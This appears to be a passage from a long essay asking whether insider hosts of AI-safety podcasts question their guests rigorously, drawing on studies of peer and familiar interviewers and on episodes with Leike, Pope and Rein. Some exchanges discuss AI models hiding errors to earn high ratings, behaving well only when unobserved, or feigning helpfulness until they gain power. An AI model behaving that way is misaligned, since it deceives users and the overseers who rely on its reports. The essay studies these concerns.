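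Ford's sources told her that people generally handle these relationships in good faith. She cautiously concludes that the ties create at least "the appearance of conflicts of interest", and she is writing about researchers and funders rather than podcast hosts. Hosts who belong to the same circles face similar pressures, but her article contains no example of one dropping a question to protect a relationship.

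Transformer shares a main funder with the field it criticises. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and Ford tells readers it is also Transformer's primary funder. So sharing a funder doesn't always keep criticism out of print, but it's harder to know whether it affects the tone. One reader praised Ford for separating individuals' motives from those of movements and companies, which the reader thought harsher critics such as Torres often fail to do. A publication with no connection to the funder might have been equally fair, or it might have pressed harder on the funder's choices.

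Other readers replied beneath the Transformer article that much of its criticism was a few years out of date. One wrote that safety organisations now look for people well outside effective altruism, and that some advertise on LinkedIn. This reader also doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another argued that fast-moving fields always exist in a bubble and that interfering with it would stop their progress. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that the community spends too little time checking its assumptions.

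The comparison with academia defends researchers better than it defends hosts. As Ford acknowledges, academics date one another so often that a couple's struggle to find jobs at the same university has a name. But a newspaper reporter who interviews a professor doesn't usually work in that professor's department or hope to be hired there. The newest host at 80,000 Hours was already on its staff, so wider recruitment may loosen the ties among researchers before it changes who interviews them.

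Disclosure is a partial remedy. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community has the opposite of a culture of disclosure, and recalled forum posts in which people suggested playing down a project's links to effective altruism. The Karnofsky episode is a clear exception. Its page on the 80,000 Hours site says that Karnofsky's wife is the president of Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy is the organization's largest funder. Karnofsky mentions his wife's position again just before he explains how a successful and careful AI company could do good, and then adds that such a company could also do a lot of harm.

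Listeners know about the marriage, so they can discount his praise for careful AI companies. But if Wiblin wanted to ask a question about Open Philanthropy's grants and didn't, listeners would have no way of knowing, and so couldn't allow for it.

### Interviews that aim to change careers

80,000 Hours has always been open about its purpose. Wiblin told listeners when introducing an earlier Karnofsky interview in 2018 that the show was partly about what to do with their careers. In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, from November 2025, Hutchinson wrote that the team hoped to guide the decisions people make in their current jobs as well as their choice of where to work. She was thinking of the growing number of decision-makers who have to deal with AI without a technical background.

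This gives the show a reason to prefer persuasive guests. Suppose two researchers know equally much about AI safety. One believes the work is urgent and can name three jobs that listeners could apply for right away. The other has spent five years in the field and can't tell whether the research has made anyone safer. A producer who judges the show by how many listeners change careers will invite the first one back, even though the second may be closer to the truth.

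People inside the movement have noticed the incentive. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that people whose goal is to get others working on AI safety may worry less about whether their arguments are solid, and that some newcomers may come to believe in the danger without fully understanding why or having faced strong counterarguments. The warning is about recruitment in general. Metcalf went further in the Hendrix interview and described a well-funded "funnel" that draws scientists and policy specialists into one ideology, but his example was spending on congressional fellowships.

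Wiblin's own remarks are better evidence about the podcast. Replying to comments on Hutchinson's announcement, he wrote that the best strategy might make the show less interesting in general, depending on whether the aim was to persuade new people, give useful material to those already becoming convinced, or improve understanding within the field. He noted that an interview could repeat points that bored regular listeners and still persuade people who found it through YouTube's recommendations. So persuasion is one thing he considers when planning episodes, although he ended by agreeing that the show needed more unexpected points of view.

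Wiblin sometimes speaks on air as one of the people trying to persuade the public. In his 2023 interview with Karnofsky, he regrets that public warnings have focused on superintelligence and neglected the danger from vast numbers of AI systems no smarter than people. He partly blames himself and others who have been trying to raise the alarm. An outside reporter might have asked Karnofsky whether the alarm was justified, while Wiblin was also considering how to raise it more effectively.

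The show has a fairly large audience for such long interviews. Hutchinson said it had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. That figure may count people twice if they follow the show on two services, and it includes people who subscribed years ago and no longer listen.

She also cited a 2023 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people what had led them towards work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% named the podcast as an important part of that influence. Respondents could name several of the organisation's programmes, and they named the podcast most often.

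Of the survey respondents who credited 80,000 Hours with a significant influence, 45% named the podcast. The figure doesn't measure how many listeners changed careers, and the share of all respondents is lower. If 300 people had answered and 100 had credited 80,000 Hours with a significant influence, 45 would have named the podcast, or 15% of the sample.

A survey like this can show which programmes people in the field remember as important, and it's useful for comparing the podcast with the job board or the website, but it can't show how many of those people would have entered the field anyway. Somebody who was already worried about AI might look for a podcast on the subject and later credit it with a decision they had nearly made. The survey also went to people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would have missed most of those who listened to several episodes and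 stayed in unrelated careers.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* has a broader sample but a similar gap, because anyone 80,000 Hours had driven out of effective altruism would have been less likely to respond. The podcast was named by 20.6% of respondents as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good, compared with 37.1% for the 80,000 Hours website. The survey also found that 9.6% thought 80,000 Hours had harmed their involvement in effective altruism. Rethink Priorities thinks this is probably because so many respondents had come across 80,000 Hours.

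The figures support the critics' case in that they show the podcast influences people who go on to work in the field. But a scrupulous debate could have produced the same 45% as a sales pitch, so they don't show that the influence is unfair.

The show's defenders can point out that it is open about its purpose. 80,000 Hours describes its guests as analysing "the case for and against working on different issues", and listeners can allow for a recruiting purpose more easily when it is stated. Careers advice also takes up little of the time. In the Karnofsky episode, the segment on jobs lasts less than eight minutes out of more than three hours. 80,000 Hours also has a reason to get the arguments right, because if the danger is much smaller than it believes, it is wasting the careers of people who trusted it.

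In a 2026 episode, Qureshi interviewed Ben Todd, her employer's co-founder, about his new book of careers advice. The interview had a clear recruiting purpose. Yet according to the 80,000 Hours summary, Todd set out three scenarios, from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explained why not everyone should plan for the earliest date. He also addressed the objection that his advice may be pointless if the job market is about to collapse. A listener who doubts the earliest date can use a slower scenario to decide whether to change careers.

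## Do people tell more, or tell it more truthfully, to someone they know?

Wiblin and Harris believe that guests are more candid with a host they trust, while the critics expect two people with the same beliefs to leave those beliefs unexamined. Social scientists have studied both possibilities because they also have to choose interviewers. Their interviewees include English doctors, jazz musicians, Dominican women and Ugandan shopkeepers, so applying the findings to podcasts takes some care.

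People can tell more to someone they know without being more truthful. A researcher might talk to a friend for an hour about when she expects human-level AI, and still give a date a few years closer to her friend's than the one she believes.

### Being questioned by a colleague

Textbooks on interviewing traditionally assumed that the interviewer and interviewee were strangers from different social groups who would probably never meet again. Jennifer Platt, a sociologist who had interviewed other sociologists about their research, questioned that assumption in a 1981 article on interviewing one's peers. Coar and Sim (2006), in *Interviewing one's peers*, asked interviewees what it was like to be interviewed by a peer.

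Coar, a general practitioner (GP), interviewed 15 clinicians in north-west England to learn how they thought about osteoarthritis and explained it to patients. Nine were GPs, three consultant rheumatologists and three physical therapists. She told them there were no right or wrong answers. In the last five or ten minutes, she asked what it had been like to be interviewed by a fellow professional.

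Many of the GPs treated the interview as an exam. When Coar reassured one GP, she replied that she would fail anyone who got the answers wrong. Another compared the interview to an oral exam and worried about having forgotten a whole branch of treatment. Five of the nine GPs asked for feedback on how they had done. One had considered reading up beforehand but decided to be spontaneous. Wiblin asks guests who arrive with notes to be spontaneous too.

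Coar and Sim think the doctors were protecting their professional identity. A social scientist might not have worried the doctors, because they wouldn't have assumed she knew the correct answers. One physiotherapist similarly said that with another physiotherapist there is always a fear that the interviewer is thinking "he's talking rubbish", whereas this interview was a chance to explain the job to someone from a different profession.

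An insider host doesn't necessarily put guests at ease. A guest on AXRP is talking to someone who can tell a good technical answer from a weak one, and may feel more exposed than with a newspaper reporter. The guest may therefore answer more carefully, which helps listeners only if the answers become more precise rather than just more cautious.

The interviews also had some of the advantages that Wiblin would expect. One GP found Coar easier to talk to than a non-professional because she understood what the GP was saying, and nobody described the experience as unpleasant. But the clinicians were giving these opinions to Coar herself, and Coar and Sim admit that this probably encouraged polite answers. Nobody outside medicine interviewed the same people for comparison, so we can't know whether they told Coar more or less than they would have told a stranger.

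Other studies of peer interviewing have had similarly mixed results. *Cultivating capacities in community-based researchers in low-resource settings* describes Sri Lankan researchers who interviewed their own friends and colleagues for a study of violence and mental health. Most thought familiarity made people more open. One had known two participants well and a third only slightly, and got less information from the third. Some others felt participants had held things back because of the relationship. These are the interviewers' impressions, and an interviewer may not notice what a friend leaves out.

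People can also say too much to someone they know, which *Peer interviewing in medical education research* lists among the known problems of the method. If podcast guests do this too, they have a good reason to want to cut passages afterwards.

Familiarity changes the interviewer's behaviour too. In *The impact of using peer interviewers in a study of patient empowerment*, which concerned people in follow-up care for cancer, the peer interviewers generally talked about themselves more than an academic researcher did, and they differed widely from one another. Two hosts from the same community may likewise interview very differently, so it would be a mistake to judge all insider shows by one.

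### When "everything goes without saying"

An interviewer who knows a group well may never hear its members explain what they all take for granted. *Research interviewers as 'knowers' and 'unknowers'* uses phrases from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and his colleagues to describe a range of relationships between interviewer and interviewee. The range runs from two members of the same culture, between whom "everything goes without saying", to "total divergence", where the two have no common language for discussing the subject.

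Howard Becker and Robert Faulkner give the best account of the first problem in *Studying Something You Are Part Of*. Both sociologists were experienced jazz players, and they were interviewing other musicians about which songs they knew and how they chose what to play. They found it hard to ask about things that "everybody knows", because the question would sound foolish coming from a musician. A saxophonist who had moved to Brazil mentioned a rhythm that his interviewer had never heard of. The saxophonist offered to spell it, named three more, saw that the interviewer didn't know those either, and moved on.

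A newspaper reporter could have asked without embarrassment what the rhythm was. A podcast host can partly avoid the embarrassment by asking on the listeners' behalf, but the guest may still wonder why a colleague needs the explanation.

The other danger is that an insider's knowledge may be wrong. Becker and Faulkner had probably spent more than a hundred years between them playing jazz and popular music. Like many players of their generation, they were sure that younger musicians didn't know enough tunes. They eventually found through interviews and observation that the younger players were learning a different repertoire, by composers such as Wayne Shorter and Herbie Hancock. The older players had often worked in groups assembled for one night, so everybody needed to know the same standard songs. Younger players more often performed for people who had come to listen, in bands that rehearsed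 their own material.

This supports the critics' worry about shared assumptions, since years of experience had made the two men more confident in a mistake. But they corrected it while remaining insiders, by talking to musicians who didn't share their background. If they had interviewed only players of their own age, almost everyone would have made the same complaint about the young, and the two men might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

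Their knowledge also let them ask questions that an outsider would have struggled to follow up. Becker asked a bass player how he managed to play a song he had never heard. The man wasn't sure and suggested they try it. Becker sat at the piano and began an obscure tune from the 1940s. When he played an E in the bass in the third bar, the bass player stopped him. The E almost certainly meant that the next notes would be E flat and then D, and from those he could work out the chords. Becker immediately saw that he would have reasoned the same way, although he had never put it into words.

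An insider's knowledge was useful here because it let them both see the unspoken rule. An interview can do the same when Filan works through a step of an argument with its author, but only if Filan asks how the guest knows something they both already accept.

Becker and Faulkner don't think a researcher has to belong to the group. They describe Eleanor Lyon, a sociologist who studied a small theatre company. She couldn't act, sing or build sets, so the director had her sit beside him at rehearsals, prompt actors who forgot their lines and write down his notes. She saw everything and had no influence over casting, so people talked to her freely. A journalist who spent several months in an AI safety office might learn the vocabulary in the same way, without depending on anyone there for a job.

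People who read an interview later can also miss what two insiders left unsaid. The Social Research Association's *Creative conversations*, a guide to having people interview each other in pairs, mentions two peers who discussed breaking a hospital policy. Some of the project's analysts couldn't tell which policy the two meant.

### An experiment in a Dominican town

Studies like these can't show whether familiarity caused a particular answer, because people who know an interviewer may differ in other ways from people who don't. Anglewicz, Akilimali and colleagues (*The relationship between interviewer-respondent familiarity and family planning outcomes*, 2019) examined surveys of more than 3,000 women in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Women who were acquainted with their interviewer had nearly twice the odds of saying that their last birth had been unintended. They may have been more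 honest, or women with many local acquaintances may have had more unintended births.

In *The Limitations of Stranger-Interviewers in Rural Kenya*, Weinreb (2006) found that interviewers from the community got more people to take part than strangers did, and collected more consistent answers from one round to the next. Consistency doesn't prove that the answers were honest, because someone can repeat the same exaggeration in every round.

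Weinreb, Guy Stecklov and Mariano Sana therefore ran an experiment in 2010 in a Dominican town they called by the pseudonym San Benito. All the respondents were women. The interviewers were outsiders from the capital, local women who didn't know the respondent, or local women who already knew her.

The local interviewers first listed everyone in the town they knew well. The team found 641 such households and randomly assigned each to an acquaintance, a local stranger or an outsider. It also sampled households that no interviewer had claimed to know, and completed 1,207 interviews in total. Because the assignment was random, any large difference in the answers probably came from the interviewer.

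Stecklov, Weinreb and Sana (2015) estimate in *Family Planning for Strangers* that, among households where an interviewer knew someone, 41% of women reported using modern contraception when an acquaintance asked, 50% when a local stranger asked and 66% when an outsider asked. The difference between acquaintances and local strangers was small enough to be chance, but the difference between outsiders and the other two groups was much too large. Whether the interviewer came from the same town therefore seems to have mattered more than personal friendship.

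The researchers suspected that women were exaggerating to the outsiders. In national surveys, which use outsiders, the Dominican Republic had the highest rate of female sterilisation in Latin America, and the rate looked implausible given the country's birth rate. The team couldn't check medical histories, so it tested honesty indirectly. Interviewers read out the names of nine supposedly famous people, two of whom the team had made up. About 22% of women interviewed by a local said they had heard of at least one invented celebrity, compared with 41% of those interviewed by an outsider.

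Among women interviewed by an outsider, 49.5% of those who claimed to know an invented celebrity said they had been sterilised, compared with 41.4% of those who didn't. With local interviewers, the figure was about 33% for both groups. This suggests that some women were trying to impress a visitor from the capital. But women who recognised neither invented name also reported more sterilisation to outsiders than to locals, so either the celebrity test missed a lot of exaggeration or some women were hiding the operation from their neighbours.

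Outsiders didn't prompt more of every kind of boasting. When asked whether they never criticised anyone or never felt sad, the women gave answers that didn't differ significantly between local and outside interviewers.

The economist Jed Friedman discussed an early version of the results in the World Bank's *When to use insiders or outsiders as survey interviewers*. On the great majority of topics, the type of interviewer made no significant difference. But when the interviewer was an outsider, respondents reported higher incomes and much more money from relatives abroad, and expressed more tolerance of homosexuals, Haitians and prostitutes. Friedman's explanation is that people hide money from neighbours who might gossip about it, and unfashionable opinions from visitors who might disapprove.

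Friedman also pointed out that the outsiders were professional interviewers and the locals were mostly beginners, so experience could explain some of the difference. Sending both groups to another town, where neither knew anybody, would have shown how much. Stecklov and colleagues looked for signs of an experience effect among the local interviewers and found that neither age nor occupation significantly affected the sterilisation answers, but that is only a rough substitute for comparing beginners with professionals.

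*A test of the stranger-interviewer norm in the Dominican Republic* (Sana, Stecklov and Weinreb, 2016) is the most direct test of truthfulness. It checked up to 18 answers per respondent, mostly against official papers she had. It found no difference in accuracy between the three types of interviewer, though respondents were more reluctant to show their papers to an outsider.

That reluctance makes the null result harder to interpret. Suppose 80 of 100 women show their documents to a local interviewer and 60 of 100 show them to an outsider, and 95% of the answers checked in each group are correct. The two groups look equally accurate, but nobody could check the answers of 40 women in the outsider's group, compared with 20 in the local interviewer's. If the women who didn't show their documents were the ones with something to hide, the outsider got worse answers. Even so, the best check on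 plain facts gives little support to either side, because knowing the interviewer made no measurable difference to accuracy.

### Familiar interviewers in Uganda

A newer experiment, *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?* (Baseler, Chen and Ginn, 2026), tested a much weaker form of familiarity among owners of tailoring shops and salons in Kampala who had answered earlier surveys about refugees. The researchers randomly assigned each owner either an interviewer who had surveyed them before or a new one. For most of the first group, the earlier contact was a survey of roughly 50 minutes, at least eight months before. The team reached 836 of the 1,067 owners it approached, and the response rate was the same for both groups.

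Familiarity made no detectable difference on most subjects. The researchers combined related answers into four scores and measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Familiar interviewers changed the score for simple business facts by 0.04, for income and business size by 0.07, and for well-being and trust by 0.03. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

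The exception was a score for agreement with prevailing norms on sensitive subjects, including refugees, domestic violence and HIV. People who spoke to a familiar interviewer scored 0.15 standard deviations lower, meaning they more often admitted to views the government and aid organisations would dislike. This gap is about the distance from the middle of the group to the 44th percentile. After the researchers adjusted for testing several scores, the probability of a result like this arising by chance was 9%, which is suggestive but above the usual 5% threshold.

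Some individual answers changed far more. Among refugees, 64% told a new interviewer that they felt connected to Uganda, and the figure was 27 percentage points lower with a familiar interviewer. Refugees made up about an eighth of the sample, or roughly a hundred people, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain. Familiarity made no difference to answers about satisfaction with politicians.

Baseler and colleagues think the less respectable answers were more honest. They can't observe anyone's real opinion, so this depends on their assumption that people who misreport their views usually do so in the approved direction. They also considered whether respondents were copying what they thought a familiar interviewer believed, but judged this unlikely in Kampala because the staff of research organisations tend to express the approved views if they express any.

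The team also tried a trust-building exercise at the start of some interviews and found no effect. Recordings showed that many interviewers had spent little time on it, so the result is weak evidence about whether a friendly chat before recording, such as Harris's 20-minute test call, would relax a guest.

### From a private survey to a public podcast

The Ugandan result is the strongest support for Wiblin's view that people say riskier things to someone they trust. But each salon owner in Kampala spoke to one person and the researchers published only averages, whereas a podcast guest is named in the episode title and anybody can listen. Trusting Wiblin may remove a guest's fear of how he will react, but not the fear of how an employer, a grantmaker or a hostile stranger on social media will. Guest review is supposed to deal with that second fear, and none of these experiments tested anything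 like guest review.

The difference is greatest for senior people in large organisations, whom Wiblin is wary of interviewing anyway. *Elite interviewing in professional organizations*, whose author has interviewed hundreds of senior professionals over 25 years, notes that these professionals work for firms that guard their public image very carefully.

It also matters whose approval the guest wants. Friedman's rule about gossip applies to AI researchers as well as to Dominican families. Suppose a researcher believes that AI will probably kill everyone and that her colleagues' favourite line of research is worthless. The first opinion could make her look odd to newspaper readers, so she may find it easier to tell Wiblin. She could lose friends and grants over the second, so she may prefer to tell a reporter who knows none of her colleagues. The research therefore supports the hosts when an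 opinion would embarrass a guest in front of the public, and the critics when it would embarrass her within the AI safety community.

The Ugandan experiment also suggests that trust doesn't require belonging to the same group. The interviewers were all Ugandan, yet the refugees answered more frankly when they had met the interviewer before. A journalist who went back to the same AI researchers year after year might gain some of their trust while remaining an outsider. In San Benito, however, being local mattered more than being acquainted, so Filan may get much of the benefit of being an insider even with a researcher he has never met.

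No document records when a guest privately expects human-level AI, so the evidence on sensitive opinions is a better guide to forecasts than the evidence on facts. Knowing the host would probably have a modest effect on a guest's forecast. If AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations would be three points. Nobody would notice that in a single interview, but it could distort an average across fifty.

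Comparing two guests on the same show might be safer, because both would be adjusting their answers for the same host. Baseler and colleagues found something similar when they looked back at an earlier experiment with the same shop owners. Familiarity lowered the sensitive scores in general but didn't clearly change the estimated effects of cash grants or information on people's views. But those estimates were imprecise, and two guests may have very different relationships with the host.

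The experiments are least useful for judging the critics' main complaint, because all the interviewers in each study used the same questionnaire. In San Benito, an interviewer had to ask a friend about contraception even if it felt awkward. A podcast host chooses the questions and can leave out awkward ones, so the only way to find out how often that happens is to examine the episodes.

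## Do these hosts ask hard questions?

Listeners can disagree about how tough an interview was. A fan of AXRP may hear Filan probing a weak argument where a critic hears two colleagues being polite to each other. Sociologists who study how reporters question presidents have the same difficulty, and they deal with it by counting features of the questions' wording.

### How to score a question

In *Historical Trends in Questioning Presidents, 1953-2000*, Clayman, Elliott and colleagues (2006) scored the questions reporters asked at presidential news conferences from Dwight Eisenhower to Bill Clinton. They divided aggressive questioning into four dimensions: initiative, directness, assertiveness and adversarialness. Their system refined one that two of them, Steven Clayman and John Heritage, had devised to compare Eisenhower's news conferences with Ronald Reagan's.

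Initiative is how much a reporter does beyond asking a simple question. Reporters show it by setting up a question with an opening statement, asking two or more questions at once, or following up. In 1953 a reporter asked Eisenhower what he made of recent peace overtures from Russia and China, a question he could have answered in almost any way. In 1983 a reporter reminded Reagan that the French had suffered a devastating defeat in Vietnam after putting their troops on low ground. The reporter then asked whether the American position in Lebanon didn't look uncomfortably similar, and how soon Reagan would move the troops.

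Clayman and colleagues measure directness, or bluntness, by the absence of cautious openings such as "I wonder whether" or "could you tell us", which make it easier for the other person not to answer. For example, one reporter asked whether Eisenhower would "care to say anything" about the loyalty and patriotism of the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow, which let him decline without seeming evasive.

Assertiveness is how strongly the wording of a yes-or-no question favours one answer. A reporter who asks "isn't it time" for action on interest rates pushes harder for a yes than one who asks "is it time".

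Adversarialness measures whether a question's content opposes the president's policies or record. In the milder form, a reporter quotes a critic and invites the president to respond. In the harsher form, the reporter treats the criticism as true and asks about something that follows from it. Clayman and Heritage used a later version of the scheme, described in Columbia Journalism Review, on more than 4,500 questions. That version has a fifth measure, accountability, for questions that ask a president to justify what he has done.

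The same method works on a podcast question. In July 2023 Jan Leike went on AXRP to explain the plan of OpenAI's new "superalignment" team, which he co-led. The team had given itself four years, until mid-2027, to work out how to align AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then have it do most of the remaining research.

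In AXRP's *24* (2023), Filan raised a criticism of this approach with Leike. The criticism was that a system able to do the research sounds dangerous, because it would have to be smart, creative, able to plan towards a goal and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong. Filan asked whether, if the team could make such a system safe, "do you even have any problems left for it to solve?"

Filan's question scores high on initiative because of its long preface. It is assertive because the word "even" favours a no, and adversarial because a no would leave the plan without a purpose. It scores low only on directness, because Filan attributes the criticism to unnamed people and leads into the question with "I guess the question almost is". A White House reporter might have left both out, but Leike would have had just as much to explain.

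A question can score high and still be bad. A reporter could begin with a false accusation, ask three leading questions about it and learn nothing, so judging a question also requires reading the reply. It also matters what the question challenges. Filan made a technical challenge when he asked whether the plan could work as Leike described it. He could also have challenged a premise, such as whether superhuman AI is coming at all, or an employer's conduct, such as whether OpenAI would keep its promise about computing power. A host might be excellent at technical challenges and never attempt the other two kinds.

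A few exchanges can show how these hosts push back, but not how often they do. Someone looking for soft questions could find plenty in the same transcripts.

### Asking Leike three times

Leike called Filan's question empirical, then answered a slightly different one about whether the new system would speed up the development of more powerful AI before it helped with safety. He thought the same amount of help from AI would do more for alignment than for capabilities, because so few people work on alignment.

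Filan asked again what the system would need to solve that the team wouldn't already have solved in order to build it. Leike said he wasn't sure he understood, and returned to an earlier part of the criticism. He argued that the system wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could give it small, well-defined tasks. Filan replied that this seemed to conflict with Leike's aim of automating 99.9% of alignment research, since working out what to do next is a large part of the job. Leike thought a person could judge whether each proposed step looked promising without waiting years to see how the project turned out.

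The third time, Filan asked which problems Leike wanted the system to solve. Leike said that ultimately it should work out how to align superintelligence. Filan then suggested that this might answer the original objection, because the team would solve the problem for a system of roughly human ability and further problems would appear as AI became smarter. "Yeah, basically," Leike said. He explained that OpenAI's main method at the time, in which people rate a system's answers, would fail once the system was doing more work than people could check. He didn't know what a full solution would look like and didn't think anybody else did either.

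This was the most useful admission in the exchange, because it shows that OpenAI was relying on AI to discover a method that nobody could yet describe. Filan got it by asking three times. But he seemed to care more about understanding the plan than about defeating it. He supplied the answer that rescued it, so listeners can't tell whether Leike would have found that answer alone.

Filan came closer to questioning the company itself when he asked about a system that might multiply researchers' output by ten or a hundred. He compared the plan with OpenAI's published view that a slower "takeoff", meaning a more gradual rise in AI's abilities, would be easier to make safe. He was not asking whether OpenAI would support the team, which turned out to be important. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place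 to products.

### Pushing back on a dissenter

A month before the Leike episode, Filan interviewed Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University and a leading researcher in shard theory. According to this theory, people and AI systems learn many separate desires that different situations activate, rather than one fixed goal that they pursue everywhere. Pope rejects several of the field's standard arguments for expecting disaster, so the episode shows how an insider treats a guest who disagrees with other insiders.

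Filan started with a pessimistic reading of Pope's own theory. He suggested that if human values form in such a complicated way, they should be very hard to reproduce in an AI system. Pope replied with several findings from machine learning and some informal tests of his own. He had asked OpenAI's models whether they would push an imaginary button that would make them hate humans. An early model accepted a bad argument for pushing it, while GPT-4 explained what was wrong with the argument.

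Filan pointed out that this reasoning didn't seem to rely much on shard theory. Pope answered that the theory shows only that current training methods can produce real values. He said it can't rule out evil ones, because some humans are evil. Filan's observation was mild, but it was one of the most revealing questions in the episode because it showed that most of Pope's optimism about AI safety came from something other than shard theory.

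They then argued about whether an AI system that behaves well in training will keep behaving well afterwards. Pope thinks it probably will, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and "always be honest" is simpler than "be honest unless nobody will notice". Filan objected that human judges make mistakes, so training may reward behaviour that merely looks good. Pope said a deceptive model would need a more complicated rule, since it would have to track whether people were likely to catch it.

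Filan reversed the argument, suggesting that "do whatever people rate highly" might be the simplest rule, and that a truly helpful model would need something extra to recognise when the ratings are wrong. Pope didn't see at first why a model would ever learn the second kind of behaviour. Filan said he was worried about the gap between what people rate highly and what is actually good, and Pope said this seemed correct.

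Suppose people rate software written by AI models after trying it for five minutes. A model that hides an error they're unlikely to find gets full marks, while one that reports the error may lose some. The ratings then favour the model that hides the error, even though everyone would prefer to use the one that reports it.

Pope's remaining defence was that training makes a model repeat the habits that earned high ratings and doesn't make it seek high ratings for their own sake. When Filan said he didn't know why Pope would think so, Pope described an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to reach cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Pope found this reassuring because the agent kept doing what it had done in training.

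Pope acknowledged that the experiment looks worrying from the programmers' point of view, since they had wanted the agent to find cheese. Filan didn't come back to this. He could have asked how anyone would know whether a model trained to be good had learned to be good or only something that matched goodness during training, as the corner had matched the cheese.

Filan moved instead to a related worry, that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations more easily than its good behaviour will. Pope thinks the opposite. He said nobody knows which proteins would start the process of building molecular machines, but everybody knows that those machines should take apart zero people. The two briefly contradicted each other about whether general scientific skill leads to new abilities. Filan then narrowed his point to say that one can become better at learning from data. Pope agreed,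 but added that an AI system would still need experimental data, which people could use to check its plans. Filan said they could talk about that for a while and changed the subject.

Pope therefore never had to explain how people would keep up with all the data. A month later, Leike told Filan that nobody would be able to look at all the work of millions of virtual researchers, which is a reason to doubt that people could keep up. Pope also added notes to the published transcript, including further evidence against Filan's pessimistic reading of shard theory. The transcript doesn't include any reply from Filan.

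Filan called his main objection to Pope "classical", and other people had already made the criticism he raised of Leike's plan. An insider host knows these arguments well, but relying on them may make the pushback uneven. Pope faced the field's standard arguments because he disagreed with them, but a guest who accepts them might never have to defend them.

Filan does ask about basic premises when a guest's work is about them. In AXRP episode *50* (2026), he interviewed Eli Lifland about *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped write about the arrival of superhuman AI. The listed topics include why superhuman AI would come in 2027 and whether misaligned AI would kill people. Filan could ask about these without the embarrassment that Becker and Faulkner felt among fellow musicians. The list shows that AXRP doesn't avoid these questions, but not how hard Filan pressed Lifland on them.

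### Two interviews about one chart

David Rein, a researcher at METR, discussed the same research with Filan and with an interviewer from outside the AI safety community. Filan interviewed him in late September 2025 and published the conversation as episode 47 of AXRP in January 2026. Filan now works at METR too.

METR's researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete computer tasks, then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that they estimate the model has a 50% chance of completing. When Filan and Rein spoke, GPT-5's time horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024.

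Filan doubted that time was a good measure of difficulty. Someone who knows how can multiply 67 by 34 in a couple of minutes, and may solve a simple differential equation just as quickly, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein called this a fantastic question and said METR wanted to leave expertise out of the measure, because AI models already answered very difficult science questions but still failed at jobs such as slightly complicated travel bookings. He hoped time was closer to measuring how many actions a model could carry out successfully, but found that idea hard to define precisely.

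Filan also asked why METR hadn't measured a task's difficulty by the share of people who succeed at it. Rein said that share would depend heavily on who attempted the task, and Filan replied that the same seemed true of time horizons. Rein wasn't so sure. He said METR averages the times of only the people who succeed, because people fail for many reasons that have little to do with how hard the task is, such as boredom or unfamiliarity with a tool.

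Counting only the successful attempts can make a large difference. If four out of ten people finished a task in about two hours and the other six gave up after five, METR would record a two-hour task. Rein accepted that failures carry some information, but thought METR would need many more participants to use it well.

Filan then asked whether METR was testing enough kinds of skill. If AI needs five abilities to start improving itself, he said, there is a huge difference between having four of them and having all five. Rein thought this was a "pretty legit concern" and said METR hadn't yet tested its results on a deliberately different set of tasks. When Filan asked about cost, Rein said models were at least ten times cheaper than people on the longer tasks, though he didn't have exact figures. He admitted that it was "pretty sketchy" to fit separate trends to 10 or 15 data points.

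These are strong technical questions, and Rein made several concessions about research he had helped produce. Filan questioned the reason for the research more gently. He asked why METR measures these abilities, and Rein described the danger that AI could take over AI research and cause very rapid progress. Rein himself said that a shortage of computing power or data might prevent this. Filan didn't pursue the point, and next asked whether METR was trying to forecast the future or describe the present.

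Filan also never asked why METR uses 50% as its main figure. Tim Scarfe did when he interviewed Rein and Beth Barnes in 2026 on Machine Learning Street Talk, a show about AI research in general. The edited transcript is The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Scarfe knows machine learning well but doesn't share his guests' main worry. He told them he isn't concerned about current models because he doesn't think they're truly intelligent.

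Scarfe said that people were using the chart to argue that software engineers might soon be unemployable, and suggested that 80% or 90% reliability would be a more relevant standard. Barnes answered that on almost every task, a model either succeeds every time or fails every time, so a 50% chance of success doesn't usually mean that it will complete a given task on half its attempts. If a company gave a model with a two-hour horizon ten different two-hour tasks, it would be more likely to find five that the model could always do and five that it could never do.

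The guests gave two other reasons. Higher reliability is harder to measure, since one failure in a hundred attempts might be an accident. A low success rate can also be an early warning, because a developer may be able to train a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed 95% of the time. These answers change how a reader should understand METR's figure. The number is so familiar to people who follow METR's work that Filan may not have thought to ask about it.

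Scarfe also asked about public use of the chart. He proposed a narrower claim, that AI is improving quickly at technical tasks with clear instructions, little background knowledge and answers that a computer can check. "Exactly," Barnes replied, before adding that even a 1% chance of an enormous change is worth knowing about. The Transcript Desk attributes Scarfe's question to Rein, and some of its other speaker labels are also plainly wrong, so it's not always clear which guest gave an answer.

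Scarfe questioned premises more than Filan did. He objected to words such as "scheming" and wondered whether models were only following a prompt and imitating science fiction from their training data. Barnes explained that people can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is genuinely helpful or is acting helpful until it has more power. A host who already accepted the term would have had less reason to ask for that explanation.

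But Scarfe missed a follow-up question that a more technical host might have asked. Barnes mentioned that on one set of research tasks, METR's friends had done very well, while outsiders with better qualifications had done worse. Scarfe agreed that qualifications are a poor guide to skill, but he didn't ask how the difference between the two groups affected the chart. If METR's friends finish a task in four hours and other professionals need eight, METR's choice of people could halve the task's recorded length.

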